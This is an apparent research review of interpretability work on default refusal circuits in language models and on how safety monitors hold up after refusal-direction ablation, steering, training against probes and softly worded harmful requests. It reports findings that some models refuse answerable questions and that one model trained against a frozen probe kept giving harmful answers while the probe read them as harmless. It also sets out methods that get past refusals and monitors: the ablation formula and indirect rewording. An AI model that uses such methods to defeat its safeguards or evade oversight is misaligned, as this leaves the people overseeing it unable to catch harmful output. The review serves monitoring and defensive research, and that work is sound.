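A model learns to continue text before it learns to act as an assistant. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". That is a sensible guess, because a sport usually follows such words in ordinary text. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of any such sports figure.

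In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features are also active when the model questions a user's premise or explains that it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them directly, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names also contributed to the apology, and these too seem to come on whenever a name appears.

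The researchers then asked about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". This time the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features specific to Jordan had activated more general features for known names and known answers (known-name features, for short), which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The known-name features allow an answer much as striatal cells allow an eye movement, by inhibiting what suppresses it.

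The "can't answer" features can prevent an answer without suppressing the sport features. A model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one word's score makes the others less likely. Suppose the only two candidates are a sport with a score of 3 and an apology with a score of 5. The probability of the sport is e^3 / (e^3 + e^5), or about 12%. If known-name features remove the push towards the apology and the apology's score falls to 0, the probability of the sport rises to about 95%, although the sport's score is still 3. A monitor that measured only the push towards the sport would find no difference.

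Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the features directly. Strengthening the known-name features in the Batkin prompt weakened the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced responses such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The experiments are good evidence that known-name features can let this model answer a question, but they don't show how many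 of its answers depend on those features.

### When the model knows the name but not the answer

The circuit can fail without any outside edit. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers running the experiment.

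None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model invented a paper. For Karpathy, several known-name features were already active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these known-name features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model eventually refused. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to switch off the safeguard even though the model did not have the answer.

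An alarm triggered by the known-name features would go off for the false citation, but it would also go off constantly for correct answers, since these features are even more active when the model correctly answers that Jordan played basketball. An alarm triggered when the "can't answer" features switch off would have the same problem. A default-on safeguard is easy to monitor only if it rarely switches off for good reasons, and this one switches off whenever the model recognises the subject. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions about people, gets 50 of those answers wrong, and has the safeguard off for all 950, then 900 of the 950 alarms will be false.

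The monitor would also need a sign of whether the model knows the particular fact. Unusually weak known-name activity, as in the Karpathy example, might be such a sign, but a single citation is not enough to set a threshold.

A model can also default to "I don't know" when it is able to answer correctly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to act as a preschool student and give the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know. When told to act as a graduate student, it correctly gave 3√3. Playing a preschool student had increased the activity of the model's "I don't know" features.

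### Evidence from other models

Features for known and unknown names also exist in smaller open models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, using the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost only on one group. In the smaller Gemma 2, one feature responded to "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responded to "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine", which don't exist.

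Steering the chat version of this model with the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly all of 100 test questions. Removing the feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally relies on that direction to refuse. The same interventions had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and the model declined to answer 316 of them, up from 132. But this kind of steering adds a signal about twice as large as the model's own activations at those layers. It shows what the feature can do at that strength, so it is weaker evidence than the weight edit about what the feature normally does.

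The match with Claude is imperfect, because strengthening the known-name feature in Gemma 2 reduced refusals only slightly, whereas the equivalent change in Claude made it invent answers. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that, unlike in Gemma 2, steering a model adapted to Polish suppressed refusals to answer as easily as it induced them. Besides favouring an apology, the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 reduces how much later parts of the model attend to the name, which they need to do to retrieve facts about it.

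Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it learned to act as an assistant. The model could apparently already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training connected that ability to declining. They also found a feature associated with uncertainty that may help with cases like the Karpathy citation. Among questions that an earlier Gemma chat model answered, this feature distinguished wrong answers from right ones about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too weak for a reliable alarm, but it means that some sign of uncertainty can remain after the model has failed to decline.

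Nobody appears to have reproduced Claude's whole circuit in another model, including the way known-name features inhibit "can't answer" features. But a collaboration between five organisations, described by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues in 2025, reproduced in small open models many findings from attribution graphs. For example, it found that Gemma 2 works out that Dallas is in Texas before naming Austin as the state capital. These results are stronger evidence for the method than for this circuit.

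*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different way for a model to give an answer it shouldn't. The researchers tested ten open models on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. They subtracted the score of the most likely word for declining from the score of the most likely word for answering, then split the difference into contributions from each part of the model. Parts that favoured answering acted mostly in earlier layers, and parts that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. On average across the models, answering scored higher than declining for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

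Protection was active here but too weak. Making the parts that favoured declining up to three times stronger cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even making these parts a thousand times stronger did not eliminate the unsupported answers.

A monitor that assumed every false answer began with an inactive safeguard would miss such cases. But the findings don't contradict the Claude circuit. Nguyen and colleagues used a different kind of question and measured large parts of each model that may contain many features. If one feature inside a part had switched off, they would have seen only a smaller contribution from the whole part.

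The results are also encouraging for monitoring. A small classifier that took each contribution as a separate input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own preferences at deciding whether to answer. Adding the contributions into one score had discarded useful information about which parts pushed in which direction.

### A default "No" in Gemma 3

The second circuit offers better evidence about inhibition because the researchers tested it on many more examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B could detect an artificial "thought" added to its activations. For the concept of bread, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on unrelated words from its activations on "Tell me about bread". They added this direction at layer 37 of 62, told the model that a thought would be injected in half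 the trials, and asked whether it detected one.

Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injection in about 38% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't. The detection rate varied by concept, from 100% for garlic to zero for silk. "Yes" is the correct answer after an injection, so the default "No" suppresses a true report in this experiment. A default could also suppress a harmful answer until other features switch the default off.

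The researchers used transcoders to rank features by how strongly each one pushed the model towards "Yes" or "No". They used the term "gates" for the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No". The most important gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept's direction or subtract it. In ordinary text, this gate activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

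Other features suppress the gates, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Most are in the layers soon after the injection. The researchers called them evidence carriers (evidence features from here on). Some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal phrases.

In these experiments, "ablating" a feature means resetting it to its value in a trial without an injection, not removing it. If a gate has a value of 10 without an injection and 4 with one, ablating it during an injection raises it from 4 back to 10, which restores the inhibition. Restoring the gates, not removing them, therefore stopped the model from noticing injections. An evidence feature usually has a lower value without an injection, so ablating it turns it down.

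The researchers also ran the opposite test, copying values from a trial with an injection into a trial without one. The table gives the share of trials in which the model then reported an injection.

| Features changed | Reset to normal during an injection | Copied into a trial without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | rises to at most 25.1% |
| 200 features that most promote "Yes" | hardly changes | stays near zero |
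| About 441,000 evidence features | falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | rises to about 10.5% |

Restoring the gates' activity prevented most of the correct reports. Copying the lower gate values into a normal trial made the model falsely report an injection up to a quarter of the time. A fall in the gates' activity is therefore enough to make the model answer "Yes" in some trials, though other parts of the model must contribute to the rest. Changing the features that most promote "Yes" made no difference in either test.

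The researchers tested the link between evidence features and gates by resetting the evidence features connected to the most important gate while injecting each of six concepts. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting only the most influential 5% also raised it substantially. Two other gates showed the same pattern. The model rarely or never noticed some of the six concepts, such as monuments, and injecting these suppressed the gate less. This suggests that the model fails to notice some injections because the default "No" stays too strong.

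A simpler explanation would be that some injections happen to push the model along a single direction that makes it say "Yes" to anything. In that case, an injection along that direction would produce a "Yes" and the opposite injection would not. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually noticed when they were injected, and injected the difference between the two concepts in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single direction cannot explain this, but it would happen if the injections reduced a gate's activity whichever way the difference was injected.

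If injecting a vector v raises the score of a linear probe at the same layer by w · v, where w is the probe's weight vector, injecting −v lowers the score by the same amount. The probe therefore can't flag both injections with one alarm threshold. A probe at a later layer could, if it gave a negative weight to a gate whose activation had fallen in both cases.

### Where the default comes from, and what else holds it in place

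Gemma's default "No" appears to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The base model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one, and the gate's characteristic pattern was much weaker. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public versions from each stage of training, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. No single subject in the preference data was necessary, so the ability may be a side effect of learning to prefer some answers to others.

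Refusal also held back the reports. The researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction and used weaker injections because the edited model became incoherent at higher strengths. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that refusal training had taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states. Further training that favoured claiming to have something comparable to human feelings over denying it also improved detection in all five models they tested.

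The gates behaved much as before in the edited model. A monitor that checked only that the gates worked normally would therefore probably have missed the loss of the refusal direction, even though this loss made a "Yes" far more likely. The Claude experiment had a milder version of this problem, since the unfamiliar-name features could not restore a refusal by themselves.

Removing the refusal direction also improved detection in four other models, including Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The researchers estimated detection in these models from the scores for "Yes" and "No". At the best settings, the gap between the rates of correct and false reports widened in every model, from 14.6 percentage points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly had no such effect. These tests don't show that the other models have the same gates. The researchers traced the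 gates and evidence features only in Gemma 3 27B, partly because few other open models have the necessary transcoders.

It is also unclear what the evidence features detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than a direct change to the activations, pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections too, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models seem to detect that their state is unusual but not what caused it. If Gemma's evidence features work in the same way, an unusual prompt might also suppress the gates, so a user might be able to switch off the default answer without access to the model's internals. Nobody has tested this on these features.

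### What a monitor could read in each circuit

Suppose "Yes" were a harmful answer and someone built a monitor for Gemma from the features that push hardest towards it. These are the 200 features that had no effect on the answer. Some of them do become more active after an injection, so the monitor might still work on the cases used to build it. But if something made the gates less active without activating those features, the monitor could miss a "Yes" answer.

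The evidence features help cause the answer, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, each contributes little, and many respond to only one concept. The gates are far fewer and lie between layers 45 and 61, so monitoring them is a more practical way to detect when the default "No" is switched off. As with refusal features, though, low gate activation is little evidence of this on most requests, because there is no reason to expect a "No" to them anyway.

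The suppressing signal is easier to find in Claude because the known-name features are active when they switch off the default, and they respond to many different names. A monitor that tracks only increases in activity can therefore detect when the default is switched off in Claude, but it can't distinguish justified cases from mistaken ones without some evidence of whether the model has learned the answer.

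## What a monitor sees when the refusal direction is removed

The defaults in Claude and Gemma switch off because other features suppress them, and a monitor can look for those features. In refusal ablation, someone with access to the model's internals deletes the refusal signal instead. The model can then answer harmful requests without any feature becoming more active, so the monitor has no such feature to look for. Whether an existing monitor still works afterwards depends mainly on how much its score relied on the deleted signal.

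### One refusal direction or several

Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues introduced the technique in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They defined the refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made a range of chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer's *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that ablated versions of models from the major open families are now publicly available.

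Later work has found more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline, from hate speech to questions that leave out necessary information. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests alike. Deleting the safety direction was more selective. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, asked for something the models couldn't do or treated them as people. An auditor who only counts refusals could therefore miss that a model no longer refuses dangerous requests.

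The technique also fails on some models. Reblitz-Richardson tried three candidate directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Deleting one turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and deleting another had no effect. Deleting the third removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that newer open models are not uniformly harder to ablate than their predecessors ("abliteration" is a common nickname for refusal ablation).

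Even when deleting one direction is enough to stop refusals, many parts of the model contribute to that direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, added to the refusal signal. The largest contributor accounted for about 12% of the heads' total, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Monitoring the direction, where these contributions add up, is therefore better than monitoring any one head.

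### How much a frozen probe loses

Let x be the activations at one token and r the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. Then r · x measures how far the activations point along r. Ablation subtracts that part and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

A frozen probe, meaning one that nobody has retrained since the edit, still uses its old weights w and constant b. At the edited layer, its score becomes

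s′ = w · x′ + b = s − (w · r)(r · x)

The loss in a probe's score depends on how strongly the request activated the refusal direction (r · x) and how much weight the probe gives that direction (w · r). Suppose r · x is 5. A probe with w · r = 0.8 loses 4 points, and one with w · r = 0.1 loses 0.5. If both originally scored the request at 8 and raise an alarm above 6, the first probe's score falls to 4 and it no longer raises an alarm. The second probe's score falls to 7.5, so it still does.

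For a given probe with positive w · r, the score falls most on the requests that activated the refusal direction most. Scores on harmless requests can rise, because r · x can be negative. If r · x is −1 on a recipe question, the score from the probe with w · r = 0.8 rises by 0.8 points. Harmful and harmless scores move towards each other, so lowering the alarm threshold would catch some of the missed requests but could also cause more false alarms.

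If a probe had a negative weight on the refusal direction, the edit would raise its score for harmful requests. With w · r = −0.8, the score for the same harmful request would rise by 4 points. As explained earlier, though, ordinary training examples rarely produce such a probe.

Llorente-Saguer's measurements suggest how large w · r might be in practice. In four small chat models, he fitted a harm direction to activations on the words of each request. It was about 73 degrees, on average, from the refusal direction computed at the last token before the answer. For a probe whose weights have a length of 1, that makes w · r about 0.3, so a request with r · x = 5 would lose about 1.5 points. Whether that stops the alarm depends on how far above the threshold the request originally scored.

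A probe that reads the last token before the answer is probably at greater risk. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations there vary along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions in all four models he tested, although each list of activations contains thousands of numbers. Unrelated directions overlap more in such a narrow space. When he drew random directions that matched the spread of OLMo's activations at this token, 5% of the comparisons had a cosine similarity above 0.41. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. Someone building a probe to detect only harm could therefore give the refusal direction substantial weight by accident. This may partly explain why the classifiers that Cao and colleagues tested missed so many requests at the last token before the answer but kept working at the last word of the request.

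Kazemi, Chegini and Safi found in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) that a single neuron can control whether a model refuses and can also detect harmful requests about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier.

The formula applies only to a probe at a layer where the direction is deleted. Later layers compute their activations from the edited ones, so a probe there may lose more or less than the formula predicts. A probe that reads only layers before the first edit loses nothing.

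### A reading that is always zero

Ablation does leave one clear sign. Since r has a length of 1, r · r is also 1, and the edited activations satisfy

r · x′ = r · x − (r · x)(r · r) = 0

This holds for every prompt, harmful or harmless. In an unedited model, r · x varies from one prompt to the next, even among harmless ones.

The raw value of r · x can be slightly above or below zero on harmless requests, so finding it at zero on a hundred recipe requests in a row would be very strange. Whoever runs the model could therefore discover from harmless traffic alone that the refusal direction had been removed, before anyone sent a harmful request. A sparse autoencoder feature can't reveal this as easily, because a refusal feature is normally at zero on harmless requests.

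The test has to allow for rounding, which can leave tiny values instead of exact zeros. This matters more for the refusal direction than for most others, because activations in OLMo-3 already vary very little along it. The host would need to know how much they normally vary along it in the original model, and check that they now vary far less.

The host also needs the right direction. Different sets of requests give slightly different estimates of r, so the person who edited the model may have deleted a direction r′ that is 20 degrees away from the host's r. Suppose the activations on a harmful request have a part of length 5 along r. Deleting r′ shrinks that length to 5 × sin² 20°, or about 0.6. The reading would be much weaker than normal but not zero, and other parts of the activations would add some variation.

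Alternatively, the host could look for any direction along which the activations never vary, which doesn't require knowing r. If each list has 4,096 numbers and the host has recorded only 1,000 tokens, at least 3,096 independent directions will show no variation, even in an unedited model, because 1,000 points can't span the whole space. The host needs many more tokens than there are numbers in each list before a direction with no variation is evidence of an edit.

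Detecting the edit doesn't show how it changed the model's behaviour. In one experiment on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction at a single layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Deleting any of five random directions didn't change which requests it refused. A reading of zero at that layer would have correctly identified the model as edited, but would have been a poor guide to whether it still refused harmful requests.

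Refusal can also weaken without the refusal direction being removed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that even steering models in random directions can make them comply with some harmful requests.

### Moral knowledge after ablation

Retraining the monitor is useful only if the model can still recognise harm after ablation. Reblitz-Richardson tested three chat models before and after an ablation that edited their weights. The table shows how many harmful requests each model refused and how often it chose the right answer in 48 moral scenarios. The requests differ from those used to measure the fall from 25% to zero reported earlier for OLMo-3.

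| Model | Harmful requests refused | Correct moral judgements |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | falls from 57.5% to 0% | 75% before, 79% after |
| Qwen2.5-7B | falls from 100% to 0% | 87.5% before, 81% after |
| Llama-3.1-8B | falls from 90% to 47.5% | 75% before, 60% after |

Deleting random directions changed the judgements of OLMo and Qwen about as much as deleting the refusal direction did, so there is no sign of a loss specific to the refusal direction in either model. In Llama, however, deleting random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%, so the loss of 15 percentage points came from deleting the refusal direction in particular. At half strength, the edit had already lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points while the model still refused 90% of the harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the change.

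Llama's refusals seem to depend on a wider range of moral information than OLMo's. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched pairs of requests that called for opposite moral judgements, first the full activations and then only the part that carried moral content. At the same depth in both models, the moral part alone reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal in Llama but only 43% in OLMo. OLMo's refusals seem to depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm, which would explain why deleting the refusal direction leaves moral judgement intact. The comparison covers very few models, which also differ in many other ways.

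Probes for moral content were 100% accurate in all three models before and after ablation, even in Llama, whose judgements got clearly worse. A probe could still read the information in Llama, but the model was using it less. The task could also have become harder for the probes without lowering their accuracy.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) gives another reason to be wary of perfect probe accuracy. Frank trained probes to recognise politically sensitive questions about China in nine open models. They reached 100% accuracy at every layer he tested, but so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 questions and thousands of numbers in each activation list, some set of weights could nearly always separate any two groups. Accuracy on topics left out of training is much better evidence. On those topics, the probes reached 94–100% at each model's best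 layer, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to chance in a similar test.

Frank divides a model's behaviour into detecting a subject, choosing how to respond to it, and producing the response. He argues that training mostly changes the second step, which he calls routing. When he removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models, the censorship largely disappeared. Three of them then answered accurately, so they already contained the facts, but the fourth often invented events. Over three generations of one model family, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero, while the slant of the answers rose to the top of his scale. A monitor that looks only for refusals would therefore miss the censorship in the newest of these models, where it was strongest.

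### Whether the harm reading survives

A monitor for dangerous requests needs a measure of harm, which is narrower than moral knowledge. Llorente-Saguer tested such a measure in four families of models, using three versions from each: the base model (not yet trained to act as an assistant), the chat model and the ablated version. Most of the models had only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, though he repeated some tests on models with up to 9 billion. He fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then tested it on 1,420 others, including 550 from collections he had not used for fitting.

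At a false-positive rate of 1%, the direction detected about 80% of harmful requests on average. Its ranking accuracy, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 98%. Ranking accuracy in the ablated models was within 0.3 percentage points of that in the original chat models. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researcher, found differences of at most 0.5 points with another kind of detector, which measures how unusual a request looks compared with ordinary ones.

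These results use directions fitted separately to each model. Llorente-Saguer also applied the chat models' directions unchanged to the ablated versions, which is closer to what a frozen monitor does. Ranking accuracy again fell by no more than 0.3 points.

That is encouraging, but ranking accuracy does not depend on the alarm threshold. If ablation lowered every score by 2 points, the ranking would stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed threshold might stop raising alarms. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful requests a monitor catches after ablation if its weights and threshold stay fixed. That number would probably drop modestly for a probe that reads the words of the request and more for one that reads the last token before the answer.

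Ordinary training can degrade a frozen probe more than ablation does. In Gemma 3, the training that turned the base model into a chat model rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction then caught only 18% of harmful requests in the chat model, while a direction fitted to the chat model caught 75%, so harm was still readable along the new direction.

A model's judgment of harm and its refusal can also differ without ablation. Zhao and colleagues found that a model may refuse a request it internally judges harmless, which would be hard to explain if both depended on the same signal. Their steering experiments, described earlier, are the main causal evidence that harm and refusal are encoded separately. Reblitz-Richardson repeated one type of test, in which adding the harm direction should reverse a model's reply to a question about a request. It reversed 33% of replies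 in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same size, so the causal evidence from this test comes from Qwen.

The harm and refusal directions are separate, but refusal depends at least partly on the model's harm reading. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that deleting a harm direction from Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B substantially reduced refusals of jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. A single edit to the harm reading can therefore weaken refusal and stop a harm monitor from raising alerts.

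A detector that survives ablation can still be inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues reported that their detector, Latent Guard, performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B across different jailbreak methods. But when Llorente-Saguer compared the two on plainly worded requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, Latent Guard caught 58% of harmful requests and Llama Guard caught 93%.

### Retraining the probe

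If a frozen probe stops working, training a new one on the edited model can work. Jiang gives a simple example. Suppose y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and the activations store it twice, as (y, y). A probe that reads only the first number fails if an edit sets that number to 0, leaving (0, y). A new probe can read the second number and be exactly as accurate as the old one was before the edit.

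In the experiments mentioned earlier, Jiang used small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. In one model trained on the odd-or-even task, a probe was 98.7% accurate before he deleted its direction, and a new probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. He then kept deleting the direction that each new probe found. In activations 128 numbers long, it usually took more than 60 deletions before a new probe did no better than guessing, and in many cases 100 were not enough. This suggests that the information was highly redundant, although none of the tasks involved refusal.

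Llorente-Saguer's results are less reassuring. He deleted the harm direction he had fitted to the words of the requests, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's ranking accuracy averaged only 60% across four chat models, where guessing would score 50%. In two of the models, it was barely better than guessing.

Part of the difference probably arises because the researchers deleted different kinds of direction. Jiang deleted the weights of one probe, while Llorente-Saguer deleted the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations. In Jiang's example, the average harmful request is (1, 1) and the average harmless request is (0, 0), so the difference points along (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which makes the two kinds of request identical, so no new probe could tell them apart. In real activations, deleting this difference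 also makes the two averages equal and removes most of the information a linear probe relies on. Some information usually remains because activations also vary within each group.

The refusal direction is also a difference of this kind, computed at the last token before the answer. Retraining should therefore help least for a probe that reads the same token at the same layer. In a close test of this, Llorente-Saguer deleted the refusal direction from recorded activations and fitted new probes. Ranking accuracy fell by 19 to 40 percentage points for probes at the last token, but changed by no more than 2 points for probes that read the words of the request at the same layer.

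Where a monitor reads may therefore matter more than how often its builder retrains it. Still, a refusal reading stuck at zero would be a good reason to retrain, and retraining takes little data. Llorente-Saguer's simplest method needed only about 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The edited model doesn't have to refuse any of them, because the labels describe the requests and not the replies.

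A monitor can also look for harm in the answer itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started from a version of Llama 3 8B without the refusal direction and fitted probes to its activations on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The researchers then trained the model to lower the probes' scores, without using any examples of refusals. When they froze the probes, the model's activations moved to the harmless side of the probes' boundary, but its answers remained harmful. When they kept updating the probes during training, harmful answers became much less common. New probes fitted after training could tell harmful from harmless text about as well as before.

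Training a model to lower a frozen probe's score is a much harder test of the probe than ablation alone, because it directly rewards the model for evading the probe. Someone who deletes the refusal direction usually isn't targeting a monitor, so the probe loses only what it shared with that direction. But if a host ablates a model and then trains it against the host's own monitor, a low score from that monitor is no longer good evidence that the answers are safe.

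The retrained model was safer but still rarely refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for an exceptionally tasty dish. A monitor that flagged every answer to a harmful request as harmful unless the model refused would have raised a false alarm.

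## Softly worded requests that both refusal and monitors miss

Removing a refusal direction requires access to a model's internals, but any user may get a similar result by wording a harmful request gently. The model then may not detect enough harm to trigger the safeguard, which is still intact. A monitor that relies on the same assessment of harm is likely to miss the requests that the model answers.

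### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test collections and used a language model to write three versions of each. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version also spells out the bad intent. Two people checked 100 sets. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. They usually agreed that the indirect version was the least explicit, but often disagreed that the blunt version was more explicit than the direct one.

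Gemma-4-31B-IT, a chat model from Google, received every version eight times. It gave harmful help at least once for 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Qwen3-32B was more compliant at every level, with counts of 482, 114 and 27. This definition is lenient, since a request counts as answered even if the model refused it seven times out of eight.

To check whether the softer requests were milder ones that the model was right to answer, Karne graded the answers against the original requests instead of the softened wording. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who read 200 such answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

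### What seven monitors caught

Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text guards, separate models that label a request safe or unsafe from its words alone. The other three used Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token) and Latent Guard. The table shows each monitor's recall on the indirect requests, and how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the monitor missed and Gemma answered. Every monitor had a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary prompts.

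| Monitor | Reads | Recall, requests Gemma refused | Recall, requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |

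Each monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, from 1.1 times as often (gpt-oss-safeguard) to 6.4 times as often (Llama Guard 3). The internal monitors had the best recall on requests that Gemma was going to refuse anyway. They flagged 87% to 99% of all the bluntly worded versions, so a developer who tested them only on those would think they worked very well.

The text guards might have caught refused requests more often because those requests were more harmful. As a rough control for severity, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and the text guards together still caught refused requests more often than the others in every category. Comparing a request with its own rewrites is more convincing. Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, with the attention probe's rate rising from 45% to 99%.

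Accepting more false alarms helps, but it means flagging many harmless requests. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attention probe still missed 93 of the 344 requests and Latent Guard missed 170.

Combining monitors also barely helped. If an alarm sounds when either of two monitors flags a request, each monitor needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false-positive rate at 1%. Under that limit, the best pair missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. An alarm that any of the seven monitors could set off missed 184. The monitors' mistakes overlap too much for one to catch what another misses, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

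### The harm reading falls with the wording

To see why the monitors failed together, Karne measured Gemma's harm reading at the end of each request, in units of the standard deviation across 10,000 ordinary prompts. At all three levels of explicitness, the requests Gemma answered averaged between +1.2 and +1.5, and those it refused averaged between +3.1 and +4.9. Latent Guard applies a threshold to this same reading. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is +2.1, which is between the averages for the two groups.

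Gemma refused 344 requests only in their blunter version. In the softer version, the harm reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower and the refusal signal was 5.7 standard deviations lower. This corresponds to the "harm reading cut" row in the small model of drive and protection, where neither alarm triggers. An alarm for a high harm reading and a weak refusal signal, which might detect refusal ablation, would not trigger either.

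Monitoring for a drop in the harm reading wouldn't help, because the reading doesn't drop while the model processes a softly worded request. It is low only compared with the reading for a blunt version, which the user never sent. By contrast, a recording of a nigral cell during a saccade includes both its normal firing rate and its pause.

Text guards seem to depend on bluntness in the same way. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added this change while the guard read indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The guard flagged 100% of them, up from 26%, even though the text was the same. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change computed only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless prompts raised the flagged share to 96%. When Karne removed the guard's harm direction from the original change,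 the guard still flagged 85%, although its harm reading hardly moved.

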